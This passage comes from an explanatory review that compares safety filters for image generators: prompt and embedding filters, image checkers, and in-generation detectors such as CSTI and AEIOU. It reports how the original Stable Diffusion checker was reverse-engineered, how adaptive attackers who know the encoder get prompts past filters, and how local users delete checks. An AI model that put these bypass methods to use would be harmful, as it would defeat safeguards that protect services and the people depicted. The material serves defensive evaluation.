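None of the three papers reports a separate test on ordinary misspellings, look-alike characters or foreign words. Their results come from synonyms, euphemisms and optimised strings. The argument from shared embeddings is most persuasive for misspellings and similar changes, since a prompt for a "tullip" that still produces a tulip has presumably kept much of the original embedding. But for these changes, the argument rests mainly on how the systems work, and there is little direct measurement to support it.

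### Several encoders, and new ones

A filter of this kind works with only one encoder. Flux.1 has two, CLIP and T5, and either could pass on a meaning that the other loses. For example, T5 might represent a long indirect description well when CLIP does not. Qi and colleagues used their existing recogniser for CLIP's embeddings and trained a new one for T5's, after shortening each T5 embedding from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. With both recognisers in place, 6.44 per cent of reworded sexual prompts and 0.41 per cent of optimised ones got through.

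A service with two recognisers can block a prompt when either score is low, or only when both are. Under the first rule, a user has to get past both recognisers, but there are more false refusals. Suppose that each recogniser misses 10 per cent of unsafe prompts and blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Together they would miss 1 per cent of unsafe prompts and block 1.99 per cent of harmless ones. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, so both changes would be smaller. The second rule would reduce false refusals, but a user would only have to fool one recogniser.

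A service that changes its generator may have to retrain its filter. *Keep It CALM* (2026) compared the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with T5 and with a larger CLIP encoder from SDXL. The researchers removed the part of each embedding that lay in directions associated with unsafe content. This changed the embeddings of unsafe prompts more than those of harmless prompts in all three encoders, but the size of the changes differed between encoders. The same general method can therefore work across encoders, although a particular filter's learned numbers and thresholds may not carry over.

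The compute needed for retraining varies widely. Latent Guard trains in about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and Liu and colleagues repeated the process for the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accuracy for known concepts fell from 0.868 to 0.843 on explicit prompts and from 0.828 to 0.801 on synonyms. They attribute the loss to the different data on which that encoder was trained, and regard the results as comparable. GuardT2I's translator took about 768 hours of graphics-card time to train. That is much less than a generator needs, but it is a burden for a service that changes models every few months.

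Qi and colleagues also suggest avoiding retraining by running the prompt through a separate copy of CLIP and applying the existing recogniser, whatever generator the service uses. This would help a company that rents a generator from another firm and has no access to its embeddings. But it gives up the main advantage of the approach, which is that the filter and the generator work from the same version of the prompt. If the generator's encoder is a language model that can interpret "Tulpe" or "郁金香" and the separate copy of CLIP can't, a user can get past the filter with either word and still get a picture of a tulip.

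## The case for checking the image

A picture of a tulip shows the same flower whether the user typed "tulip", "tullip", "Tulpe" or "郁金香". A forbidden picture is usually harmful because of what it shows, so a classifier that inspects the picture doesn't need to recognise every way of asking for it.

An altered prompt does damage only if it still produces nearly the same picture as the original prompt would. If the original picture scores above an output check's threshold, a nearly identical one will normally score above it too. The check is therefore more likely to block an image the more closely it resembles the forbidden one.

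An output check can also distinguish between safe and unsafe pictures made from the same prompt with different starting noise. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) generated ten pictures from each prompt in three collections, changing the starting noise each time. In one collection, CoPro, 56.1 per cent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 21.4 per cent of all the pictures were unsafe, so those prompts produced unsafe pictures about 38 per cent of the time. A filter that works from the prompt alone has to block all ten pictures or none, and blocking them would remove about six acceptable pictures on average.

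Some services would want to refuse all ten anyway, since a person who gets a harmless picture can try again. Repeated attempts are a problem for output checks too. If a check misses 5 per cent of unsafe pictures and its errors are independent, a user whose prompts produce ten unsafe pictures has a 40 per cent chance of receiving at least one of them.

### Stable Diffusion's original safety checker

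Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with an output check but did not document how the check worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the rules from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into an embedding. It then compares this embedding with 17 stored embeddings, each computed from a word or phrase for a sensitive concept. It blacks out the picture if

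cos(picture, conceptᵢ) > tᵢ

for any concept i, where tᵢ is that concept's own threshold. This works because CLIP's training placed pictures close to their captions. If "tulip" were on the list, a picture of a tulip would be close to that word's embedding even if the user had never typed it.

The checker also has three "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for all 17 ordinary concepts. Suppose the threshold for "tulip" is 0.25, and a match with the special concept "botanical garden" lowers it to 0.23. A picture with a similarity of 0.24 to "tulip" would then pass if it showed tulips in a kitchen, but not in a botanical garden.

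The developers published the stored embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues embedded many candidate words and compared the results with the stored values. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content, and the special concepts were depictions of children. The checker did not screen for violence. The developers said they hid the words to spare users explicit language, but this also made it hard for companies building on Stable Diffusion to find out what the checker didn't cover.

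The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures when the researchers asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but it blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's or with "a man". A single embedding for the whole picture can also give too little weight to one detail in a busy scene, so the researchers suggest checking parts of the picture separately.

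*UnsafeBench* compared this checker with seven other classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some from image generators. It used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of blocked pictures that are really unsafe:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*UnsafeBench* (2024) reports that the checker scored 0.833 on sexual content in web pictures and 0.727 in generated ones. The checker and two similar classifiers often missed generated pictures in artistic styles or arranged in grids. A picture's style can help it get past a classifier, much as a misspelling can help a prompt get past a text filter.

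### Newer image classifiers

Many recent output checks use vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one with 4 billion parameters. It receives a picture, a written rule and the question of whether the picture breaks the rule. The program then turns the probabilities that the model gives to the answers "Yes" and "No" into a score:

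score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

The constant T controls how strongly the score responds to differences between the two probabilities, and α pulls the score towards 0.5. With T = 1, α = 0.1, P(Yes) = 0.6 and P(No) = 0.2, the score is 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.7. A service can choose its own threshold for this score, whereas some earlier models gave only a verdict.

Google tested the model on about 500 generated pictures for each of three rules. The model caught 89.7 per cent of the sexual pictures, 91.9 per cent of the dangerous ones and 90.4 per cent of the violent ones. Its F1 score for sexual content was 0.886 on Google's pictures but only 0.642 on pictures from *UnsafeBench*, which Google had relabelled under its own rules. The relabelled set contained fewer unsafe pictures, which tends to lower precision and therefore F1. But Google's own test pictures came from much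 the same process as many of its training pictures, so the lower score is probably a better guide to how well the model would work on another service.

The original Stable Diffusion checker is much less accurate than a newer classifier, Moderation API. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The original checker matched their labels on 59.0 per cent of the pictures, and Moderation API on 89.2 per cent. Part of the difference is probably because the original checks only for sexual content.

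### Checks on an unfinished picture

An in-generation check is meant to keep the advantages of inspecting the picture without waiting for it to be finished. The program has to find signs of the final picture in a latent that still looks like noise. Liu, Zhang and Long showed that such signs appear very early. They gave Stable Diffusion one prompt for the first step and an unrelated prompt for all the others, and the finished picture still contained elements of the first prompt.

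**In-Generation Detection (IGD)** checks the network's noise prediction at step 5 of 50. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*Seeing It Before It Happens*, 2025) reasoned that prompts leading to similar pictures should produce similar predictions, however they are worded. When they plotted plain and adversarial prompts for sexual content, the text embeddings formed two separate groups but the noise predictions overlapped. They trained a five-layer classifier on the predictions from 1,400 plain unsafe prompts and 1,400 ordinary picture captions, with no adversarial examples. It correctly classified 91.0 per cent of plain prompts and 93.9 per cent of adversarial ones.

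These figures describe prompts rather than the pictures generated from them. The plain unsafe prompts came from I2P, a collection written by real users, and IGD caught about 90 per cent of them. But Liu, Zhang and Long found that only 32.3 per cent of the pictures generated from I2P were unsafe. They used a different generator, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that IGD stops many pictures that would have been acceptable. IGD may have learned to recognise the kind of prompt in I2P, which differs in style from a picture caption. Its accuracy was also highest at step 5 and lowest at step 15, which is odd if IGD relies on the picture, because the picture becomes clearer with every step.

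Liu, Zhang and Long avoided this problem by labelling each picture separately, so the same prompt could count as safe with one starting noise and unsafe with another. Their detector, Wukong, runs at step 10 and reuses part of the drawing network. That network normally compares each region of the forming picture with the words of the prompt to determine what to draw where. Wukong instead compares the regions with seven fixed words, one for each kind of harm. If "tulip" were one of these words, a region where a tulip was forming should match it even if the user had typed "Tulpe".

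Generating a picture up to step 10 and checking it takes about 1.9 seconds, while finishing the picture and running an image classifier takes more than 10 seconds. Liu, Zhang and Long say Wukong is about as accurate as image filters, but they compare it only with text filters in their experiments. Wukong also depends on the U-Net, the type of image-generating network in older versions of Stable Diffusion, and they leave extending Wukong to newer designs for future work.

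**FlowGuard.** This system turns the latent into a rough picture and gives that to an image classifier. Its fast decoder is a single linear formula,

picture = W × latent + b

where W and b are learned numbers. Yang, Fan and colleagues found that 100 pairs of latents and pictures were enough to learn a formula that produced recognisable pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. The program then blurs away fine detail, where the noise does most damage. The researchers trained the classifier on nearly finished pictures before moving on to noisier ones.

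The classifier works on pictures, so one copy can serve many generators, and each new generator needs only its own W and b. At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 scores were between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. The lower scores on new generators matter for a service that changes models often. On SDXL, one of the four, FlowGuard caught only 66 per cent of unsafe pictures.

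### CSTI

Li and colleagues call their detector Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, or CSTI. At each step, most generators run the drawing network once with the prompt and once without it. CSTI records the activations, or internal values, of one layer in both runs and subtracts them:

D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

Both runs start from the same noise, so the subtraction should remove much of the noise's effect and leave mainly the effect of the prompt. CSTI needs no extra run of the network because the generator already does both.

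D contains a value for every channel at every position in the picture. A channel is one feature that the layer measures everywhere. CSTI summarises the N values d₁ to d_N of each channel with two numbers, the mean and the root mean square (RMS):

mean = (d₁ + … + d_N) / N

RMS = √((d₁² + … + d_N²) / N)

For each channel, the mean shows the direction of the change and the RMS shows its size. In a layer with only four positions, for example, differences of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a mean of 1 and an RMS of 1. Differences of 3, −3, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0, as if the prompt had done nothing, but an RMS of about 2.24. Using both measures gave an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.917 for the mean alone and 0.885 for the RMS alone. Neither number depends on where in the picture a change occurred, so a tulip on the left should give much the same summary as one on the right.

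CSTI takes these summaries at steps 5, 10 and 15 and joins them into one list. A layer with 1,280 channels would give 2 × 3 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers. That is too many to learn from directly, because Li and colleagues trained each detector on only 144 examples of the forbidden concept and 256 harmless ones. They therefore used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the combinations of numbers that vary most across the examples, and kept 128 combinations, v₁ to v₁₂₈. A linear classifier multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results:

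score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₂₈v₁₂₈ + b

Three more complicated classifiers did worse on average, so the image-generating network apparently separated forbidden from harmless subjects in a simple way. The training examples included no adversarial prompts.

CSTI makes a single decision, after step 15 of 50. It stops the generation if no more than 14 of another 200 harmless examples score as high as the new prompt, so a service can set the threshold without collecting any adversarial prompts. An accepted picture continues exactly as it would have without the check. Li and colleagues timed complete and stopped generations on one graphics card:

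| Generator | Full picture | Stopped after step 15 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.7 s | 0.8 s | 70.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.4 s | 0.7 s | 70.2% |
| SDXL | 6.6 s | 1.9 s | 71.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 s | 8.2 s | 61.4% |
| Z-Image | 62.4 s | 23.5 s | 62.2% |

Skipping 35 of 50 steps should save about 70 per cent. The last two generators probably save less because they have much larger text encoders, which must run before the first step even if the check later stops the picture.

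CSTI had the highest average detection rate of the seven detectors that Li and colleagues compared. It measures how the drawing network responds to the prompt, so it is somewhere between an embedding filter and an output check. Its labels depend on the subject of the prompt, and the researchers want it to stop a risky prompt even if the resulting picture would have been harmless. If "Tulpe" and "tulip" cause the same response, CSTI should treat them alike, but Li and colleagues didn't test foreign words or ordinary misspellings separately.

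The method also has practical limits. A service with three generators and ten forbidden concepts would need 30 detectors. Some fast generators are trained to follow prompts without the second run, so a service using one would have to add that run just for the check.

### Changing the picture instead of blocking it

Other methods try to prevent forbidden pictures instead of detecting them. Erased Stable Diffusion changes the generator's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, while Safe Latent Diffusion steers each step away from unsafe content without changing the weights. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects the picture near the end of generation, marks any unsafe region and paints up to five replacements for it. The system chooses the best replacement that is safer, fits the prompt and looks natural. If tulips were forbidden,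 a user who asked for a tulip in a vase might get a vase of something else. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts from 8.25 to 1.94 per cent, but the repair typically adds seven or eight seconds for each step at which it runs. If no replacement is good enough, the system keeps the original picture, so a service would still need a check that can block it.

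### Harm that the picture doesn't show

Image classifiers can have blind spots just as text filters do. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, studied pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. They collected 500 generated pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and measured how many each check caught:

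| Check | What it receives | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | picture | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | picture | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | picture | 14.6% |
| ImageGuard | picture | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | picture and prompt | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | picture | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | picture | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | picture | 90.8% |

ShieldGemma 2's three standard rules cover sexual, dangerous and violent content but not forgery, which may explain part of its low score. Google also warns that the model isn't designed for pictures whose harm depends on the text in them.

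Defenders of image checks can reply that a service no longer has to accept a classifier's fixed categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives the policy along with the picture. Of the test's 265 pictures, 262 are acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another, so a classifier that always gives a picture the same label must make mistakes. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained to apply whatever policy it receives, averaged 76.9 points out of 100, which leaves room for many errors. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar model that learns to recognise unsafe content before it learns to apply policies. With either model, a service that wanted to forbid something new could write a rule instead of training a new classifier.

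Better instructions can also help a general model. For the last row of the table, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three conditions for each of five harmful uses: the picture has to contain the relevant content, the harm has to be substantial, and the picture's design has to support it. If someone asked for a fake certificate for a rare tulip bulb, the model would check whether the picture shows a certificate, whether the false claim could cause real harm, and whether the layout makes it convincing. It would then check for an exception, such as the word "specimen" printed across the page. These instructions raised the detection rate by 28 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 blocked none of 200 harmless pictures in similar formats. The researchers wrote the conditions for the same five uses they tested, so the gain may be smaller for other uses.

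Llama Guard 4's results weaken the case for checking the picture alone, because its detection rate almost tripled when it also received the prompt. A certificate made as a prop for a play can look the same as a forgery, and the request may be the only way to tell them apart. A realistic picture of a private person also doesn't show whether that person agreed to it. For these harms, the claim that the harm lies in the picture is only partly true.

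People don't always agree about pictures either. The annotators for *UnsafeBench* reached a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two people who labelled pictures for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached 0.79.

### The cost of waiting

Checking the output wastes some computation, but often not much. Suppose 1 request in 100 leads to a forbidden picture and every picture takes the same time to generate. A service that checks only finished pictures then spends 1 per cent of its generating time on pictures it throws away. Stopping them after step 15 would reduce this to between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent. The saving is larger for a service that attracts many forbidden requests, or automated programs that try thousands of prompts.

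The check can cost more than the discarded pictures because it has to run on every picture. In the *UnsafeBench* tests, GPT-4V, a large vision-language model from OpenAI, took about 50 minutes and 20 dollars to classify 1,000 pictures. At that price, checking 4 billion pictures would cost 80 million dollars, and a service generating that many each week would pay that amount weekly. Prices have changed since 2024, but costs on this scale explain why services want small classifiers such as ShieldGemma 2, or checks such as CSTI that reuse the generator's own calculations.

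### Generators that users run themselves

Anyone who downloads a generator can delete its output check. Stable Diffusion's safety checker was a separate module in public code, and the generator still worked without it. The developers added the checker only three days before the public release.

Someone who runs the generator on their own computer can also remove a blocklist, Latent Guard or CSTI, so this weakness of image checks is no reason to prefer a text or embedding filter, though it does favour changing the generator itself. Rando and colleagues argue that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. A generator that had never trained on pictures of tulips, for example, would draw them badly, and a user who wanted better ones would have to collect tulip pictures and train it further. A company that runs the generator on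 its own computers doesn't have this problem, because its users can send prompts and receive pictures but can't remove the check.

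## Whether the gains hold on prompts a filter has not seen

A company that runs its own generator can stop users from removing its checks, but it can't control what they type. Developers report detection rates above 90 per cent for several embedding filters and in-generation checks. Those rates matter to a service only if they hold for prompts the developers didn't have.

### Three levels of test

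Suppose a developer trains a filter to block requests for tulips, using part of a long list of misspellings. The easiest test uses the rest of the list, such as "tlip" if the training data contained "tullip" and "tulpi". A harder test uses a kind of prompt that was not in the training data, such as the German "Tulpe" or a description of the flower. In the hardest test, an adaptive attacker studies the finished filter and looks for prompts that get past it.

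A filter's success on an easier test is weak evidence that it will succeed on harder ones. Liu and colleagues found Latent Guard almost as accurate on held-out concepts as on known ones, but the same language model had written all the captions. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran Latent Guard on more than 33,000 prompts from other sources. It caught only 50 per cent of the unsafe prompts and blocked 14 per cent of the harmless ones.

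Filters for language models have similar trouble. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, 2024) compared 18 defences and found that their performance varied greatly with the style of attack. On new kinds of attack, simple methods could perform about as well as many of the most advanced ones.

Whether a collection of prompts counts as new depends on the filter. I2P was new to SafeGuider, but the training data for the detector in *AEIOU* included a sample of it.

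### SafeGuider and ten other defences

Qi and colleagues compared SafeGuider's recogniser with ten other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four were text filters: the moderation services of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and a small open model called NSFW Text Classifier. GuardT2I works from the prompt's embedding, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker inspects the finished image. The other four change how the generator generates images: Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), SafeGen, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at two strengths.

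The researchers had trained SafeGuider on parts of two unsafe collections, META and MMA-Diffusion, and they tested it on the remaining parts. The other four collections were new to it. META, I2P and SneakyPrompt mostly contain readable prompts with indirect wording, while MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D contain optimised strings. The table gives the miss rate for sexual prompts, in per cent:

| Defence | META (known kind) | MMA-Diffusion (known kind) | I2P | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
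|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.9 | 30.3 | 91.0 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 70.2 |
| Microsoft Azure | 83.0 | 15.5 | 82.0 | 19.0 | 2.1 | 35.3 |
| Amazon | 86.0 | 13.0 | 85.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 63.0 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 37.9 | 3.4 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| GuardT2I | 26.3 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| Safety checker | 64.5 | 53.1 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 7.4 | 28.8 |
| ESD | 21.4 | 51.1 | 32.4 | 38.5 | 84.8 | 77.9 |
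| SLD, medium | 32.8 | 90.7 | 55.0 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| SLD, maximum | 16.0 | 84.8 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 81.2 | 91.3 |
| SafeGen | 14.0 | 19.1 | 54.1 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 70.0 |
| SafeGuider | 2.1 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

SafeGuider had the lowest miss rate on every collection. On I2P it missed 5.5 per cent of the sexual prompts, compared with 25.5 per cent for GuardT2I and 91.0 per cent for OpenAI's service.

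SafeGuider's miss rate on readable prompts was 2.1 per cent for META, 5.5 per cent for I2P and 2.8 per cent for SneakyPrompt. The four text filters and GuardT2I missed a smaller share of I2P and SneakyPrompt than of META, so these two collections don't seem harder in general. SafeGuider probably did worse on them because the prompts were new to it. The losses were small, though. On prompts about violence, hate and other non-sexual themes, SafeGuider missed 1.34 per cent of META and 1.40 per cent of I2P. On optimised strings, its miss rate was lower for I2P and SneakyPrompt than for MMA-Diffusion.

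The rows use different measures, however. For the text filters, GuardT2I and SafeGuider, a miss is a prompt that gets through, whatever the generator then draws. For the four altered generators, the researchers made three pictures from each prompt and used an image classifier to check them for unsafe content. If a text filter accepts 20 of 100 prompts and the generator draws something unsafe from 12 of them, the filter scores 20 per cent, but an altered generator that produced the same 12 unsafe results would score 12 per cent. In this respect the altered generators had the more lenient measure, and most of them still did badly on optimised strings.

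The measure used for the safety checker, the only image check in the comparison, is unclear. Qi and colleagues say they scored it like the text filters. If so, it blocked 79 per cent of I2P's non-sexual prompts, which is hard to believe because the checker's 17 ordinary concepts are all sexual. The figures may instead be shares of unsafe pictures. Either way, the checker dates from 2022 and poorly represents current image classifiers.

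### What the miss rates leave out

A filter can achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking every prompt. Miss rates alone don't show how close GuardT2I came to doing this. It blocked 73 per cent of the harmless captions from Conceptual Captions and 48 per cent of those from COCO, another collection of captioned pictures. SafeGuider's recogniser blocked 0.70 and 0.15 per cent of the same captions, respectively.

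Subtracting the share of harmless prompts blocked from the share of unsafe prompts caught gives a rough correction. A filter that blocked prompts at random would score zero. For I2P's sexual prompts and the COCO captions, in percentage points:

| Filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| Amazon | 15.00 | 1.25 | 13.75 |
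| Microsoft Azure | 18.00 | 0.15 | 17.85 |
| GuardT2I | 74.54 | 47.66 | 26.88 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 75.00 | 35.13 | 39.87 |
| SafeGuider | 94.52 | 0.15 | 94.37 |

SafeGuider still leads after this correction, which supports the case for filters that use the generator's encoder. But GuardT2I also uses that encoder and performs worse than a small classifier that works on plain text, so much also depends on what a developer builds on top of the encoder.

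### CSTI and six other detectors

Li and colleagues tested CSTI against three prompt filters and three other in-generation checks: IGD, Wukong and the detection part of a system called DAG, which looks for harmful concepts in the network's links between words and image regions. They made the comparison fairer by adjusting every detector to block at most 5 per cent of the same 300 harmless prompts.

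The researchers had fitted CSTI to plain examples of each forbidden concept, so the adversarial prompts were a new kind for it. The table gives average detection rates, in per cent:

| Detector | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SDXL | SD 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Latent Guard | 40.3 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GuardT2I | 40.0 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 40.3 |
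| DAG | 49.3 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Wukong | 84.2 | 86.9 | 80.0 | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| IGD | 90.8 | 87.1 | 83.8 | 75.9 | 79.8 |
| CSTI | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 92.4 | 95.8 |

The text classifier's figure is the same for every generator because it processes only the prompt. CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection. Its rate also fell less than IGD's on newer generators. On MMA-Diffusion's optimised strings, IGD's rate fell from 93.8 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 36.9 per cent with Z-Image, while CSTI's fell from 95.6 to 92.9 per cent.

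The averages understate how well GuardT2I and, to a lesser extent, Latent Guard catch nudity prompts. Li and colleagues used six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, but weighted the two subjects equally. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, GuardT2I caught 59 per cent of the nudity prompts on average and only 21 per cent of the violence prompts. CSTI still did much better, catching 98 and 92 per cent.

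These results favour checks that use the drawing process over the three prompt filters in the table. They don't show that such checks are better than prompt filters in general, because the comparison leaves out SafeGuider and any language model acting as a moderator. The only raw-text filter tested is a small classifier released in 2022, which Li and colleagues ran without training it on their own concept examples.

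A threshold can also fail to carry over to new prompts. Li and colleagues tested one-step versions of CSTI, with thresholds set to block no more than 7.5 per cent of harmless prompts. On other harmless prompts, these versions blocked 10.4 to 15.9 per cent on average. The full version, which combines three steps, blocked 4.2 per cent under the same procedure.

### Why GuardT2I looks both strong and weak

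GuardT2I caught about three quarters of I2P's sexual prompts in one comparison and only 40 per cent of unsafe prompts in the other. Much of the gap comes from the threshold, as two further results from Wang and colleagues help to show:

| Test of GuardT2I | Harmless prompts blocked | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| *AEIOU*, strict threshold | 1.0% | 34.9% |
| CSTI comparison, SD 1.4 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
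| *AEIOU*, threshold chosen on training data | 7.8% | 71.0% |
| SafeGuider comparison, COCO and I2P | 47.7% | 74.5% |

GuardT2I caught more unsafe prompts whenever it also blocked more harmless ones. The tests used different prompts, so the rows don't form a single curve, and the threshold can't explain all the variation in the results. For example, GuardT2I caught 86 per cent of P4D prompts in the *AEIOU* test but only 48 per cent in the CSTI comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.4, although its false-refusal rate was not much lower there.

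The last two rows also differ on harmless prompts. Both tests used COCO captions, but GuardT2I blocked about six times as many in the SafeGuider comparison. Wang and colleagues had removed captions containing sensitive words, which would lower their figure. But COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so that alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of 40 percentage points. The two teams probably set up GuardT2I differently.

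OpenAI's service, by contrast, blocks too few prompts at its standard setting. In the *AEIOU* test, it caught 30 per cent of unsafe prompts and blocked only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues allowed it to block 1 per cent of harmless prompts, it caught 50 per cent of unsafe ones. An image generator that applies its own threshold to OpenAI's scores can therefore improve detection considerably without a new filter.

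AUC doesn't depend on a filter's threshold. Yang and colleagues, who developed GuardT2I, reported an AUC of 0.931 for their filter on I2P's sexual prompts and 0.919 for OpenAI's service. On this evidence, most of the gap between missing 25.5 and 91.0 per cent of such prompts comes from where the thresholds were set. Thresholds alone don't explain the gap on the optimised strings in MMA-Diffusion, for which GuardT2I's AUC was 0.989 and OpenAI's was 0.730. This fits the argument for shared embeddings, since the generator's encoder maps an optimised string to a meaning that another model may not detect.

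With false refusals fixed at 1 per cent, two of the four commercial text services in the *AEIOU* test caught more unsafe prompts than both established embedding filters. OpenAI's service caught 50 per cent and Microsoft's caught 43 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for GuardT2I and 17 per cent for Latent Guard. Amazon's and Alibaba's services caught 30 and 18 per cent, less than GuardT2I. Embedding filters evidently do not always perform better than text filters.

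### A detector inside the encoder

Wang and colleagues' own detector, also called AEIOU, did far better than any of these. It uses values from inside the text encoder instead of its final output. Each encoder layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to combine information from different tokens. For each head, the method finds the direction that best separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones. It then measures how far a new prompt lies along each direction and averages the results.

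AEIOU caught 98.4 per cent of unsafe prompts with a false-refusal rate of 1 per cent. The researchers also trained a version without any adversarial prompts, so all five adversarial collections contained a kind of prompt it had not seen. It caught between 98.1 and 100 per cent of each, almost the same as the standard version. This is the best evidence so far that a filter using the generator's encoder can handle new kinds of prompt.

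AEIOU's performance with only ten training examples complicates this interpretation. Trained on five harmless and five unsafe prompts, it still caught 91.7 per cent of unsafe prompts and blocked 2.8 per cent of harmless ones. Five prompts are too few to illustrate sexual content, violence, hate speech and self-harm in any detail. The encoder may already represent all of these in a similar way, so a few examples are enough to find the direction. Or the detector may have picked up an easier difference, because all the harmless prompts were COCO captions, which are plain descriptions of photographs, while I2P's prompts came from Lexica, a website for users of image generators. A test with harmless prompts from Lexica would help to distinguish these explanations.

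### Text and embeddings with the same training data

*InGuard*, a paper by Alibaba researchers, describes a more controlled comparison of text and embedding filters. The researchers had a vision-language model write English and Chinese prompts from real pictures to create a dataset called RevGen. They then compared two classifiers built on separate language models with small classifiers built on the encoders of five current generators. Each classifier assigned every prompt a severity level for pornography and another for gore. The training and test prompts came from different pictures but were written by the same process, so the test prompts were new but of the same kind as the training prompts.

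The classifiers on the generators' encoders chose the right level for pornography 93.0 to 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.7 per cent for the better separate classifier, so they made between a quarter and a third fewer errors. They also raised false alarms on 3.8 to 6.6 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0 per cent for the separate classifier.

This supports the embedding approach, but the advantage is much smaller than in the SafeGuider comparison, where the text filters had no special training on image prompts. The advantage may also come from using a larger model rather than from using the same encoder as the generator. The better separate classifier has 282 million parameters, while several of the generators' encoders are language models with between 4 and 8 billion, and a separate language model of that size might do just as well.

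### When the attacker knows the filter

An adaptive attacker has to get a prompt past the filter and still obtain a forbidden picture. Qi and colleagues therefore multiplied two shares:

success rate = share of prompts accepted × share of accepted prompts that produce nudity

They started from the P4D collection. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 87.22 per cent of its prompts succeeded without a defence and 0.46 per cent succeeded with SafeGuider. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the generator and the filter. When the attacker aimed only to get past SafeGuider, 7.34 per cent of prompts got through, but 13.33 per cent of those produced nudity, for a success rate of 0.98 per cent. The best balance between getting past the filter and producing nudity raised the success rate to 1.84 per cent.

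The result supports the argument that the attacker's aims conflict when the filter uses the generator's own embedding. Most of the altered prompts that got past SafeGuider had lost the content that made them harmful. Yang and colleagues similarly found that prompts that got past GuardT2I tended to produce much poorer pictures.

The percentages for P4D in the main comparison appear to reflect only a few prompts, however. They fit a collection of 218, in which 0.46 per cent is one prompt and 1.84 per cent is four. A low success rate per prompt also doesn't mean that few attackers will succeed, because a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.84 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give an 84 per cent chance of at least one forbidden picture, though real attempts are not independent and a service can suspend an account after repeated refusals.

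Wang and colleagues tested AEIOU on 100 unsafe target prompts. An attacker with no knowledge of the system's details succeeded with none of the prompts, compared with 46 per cent without AEIOU, according to human judges. An attacker who had a copy of the text encoder and knew how the defence worked succeeded with 28 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without it. The researchers then added 25 of the successful prompts to the training data and gave them extra weight, which reduced the success rate to 6 per cent.

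AEIOU's 28 per cent is much worse than SafeGuider's 1.84 per cent, even though both filters use the text encoder and AEIOU caught over 98 per cent of unsafe prompts in the ordinary test. These figures are not enough to conclude that SafeGuider is more robust, because the tests used different starting prompts and differently designed attacks, and any filter looks good against a weak attack. The lower figure after retraining was measured on the same type of attack that supplied the new training examples, so it may not hold for other types.

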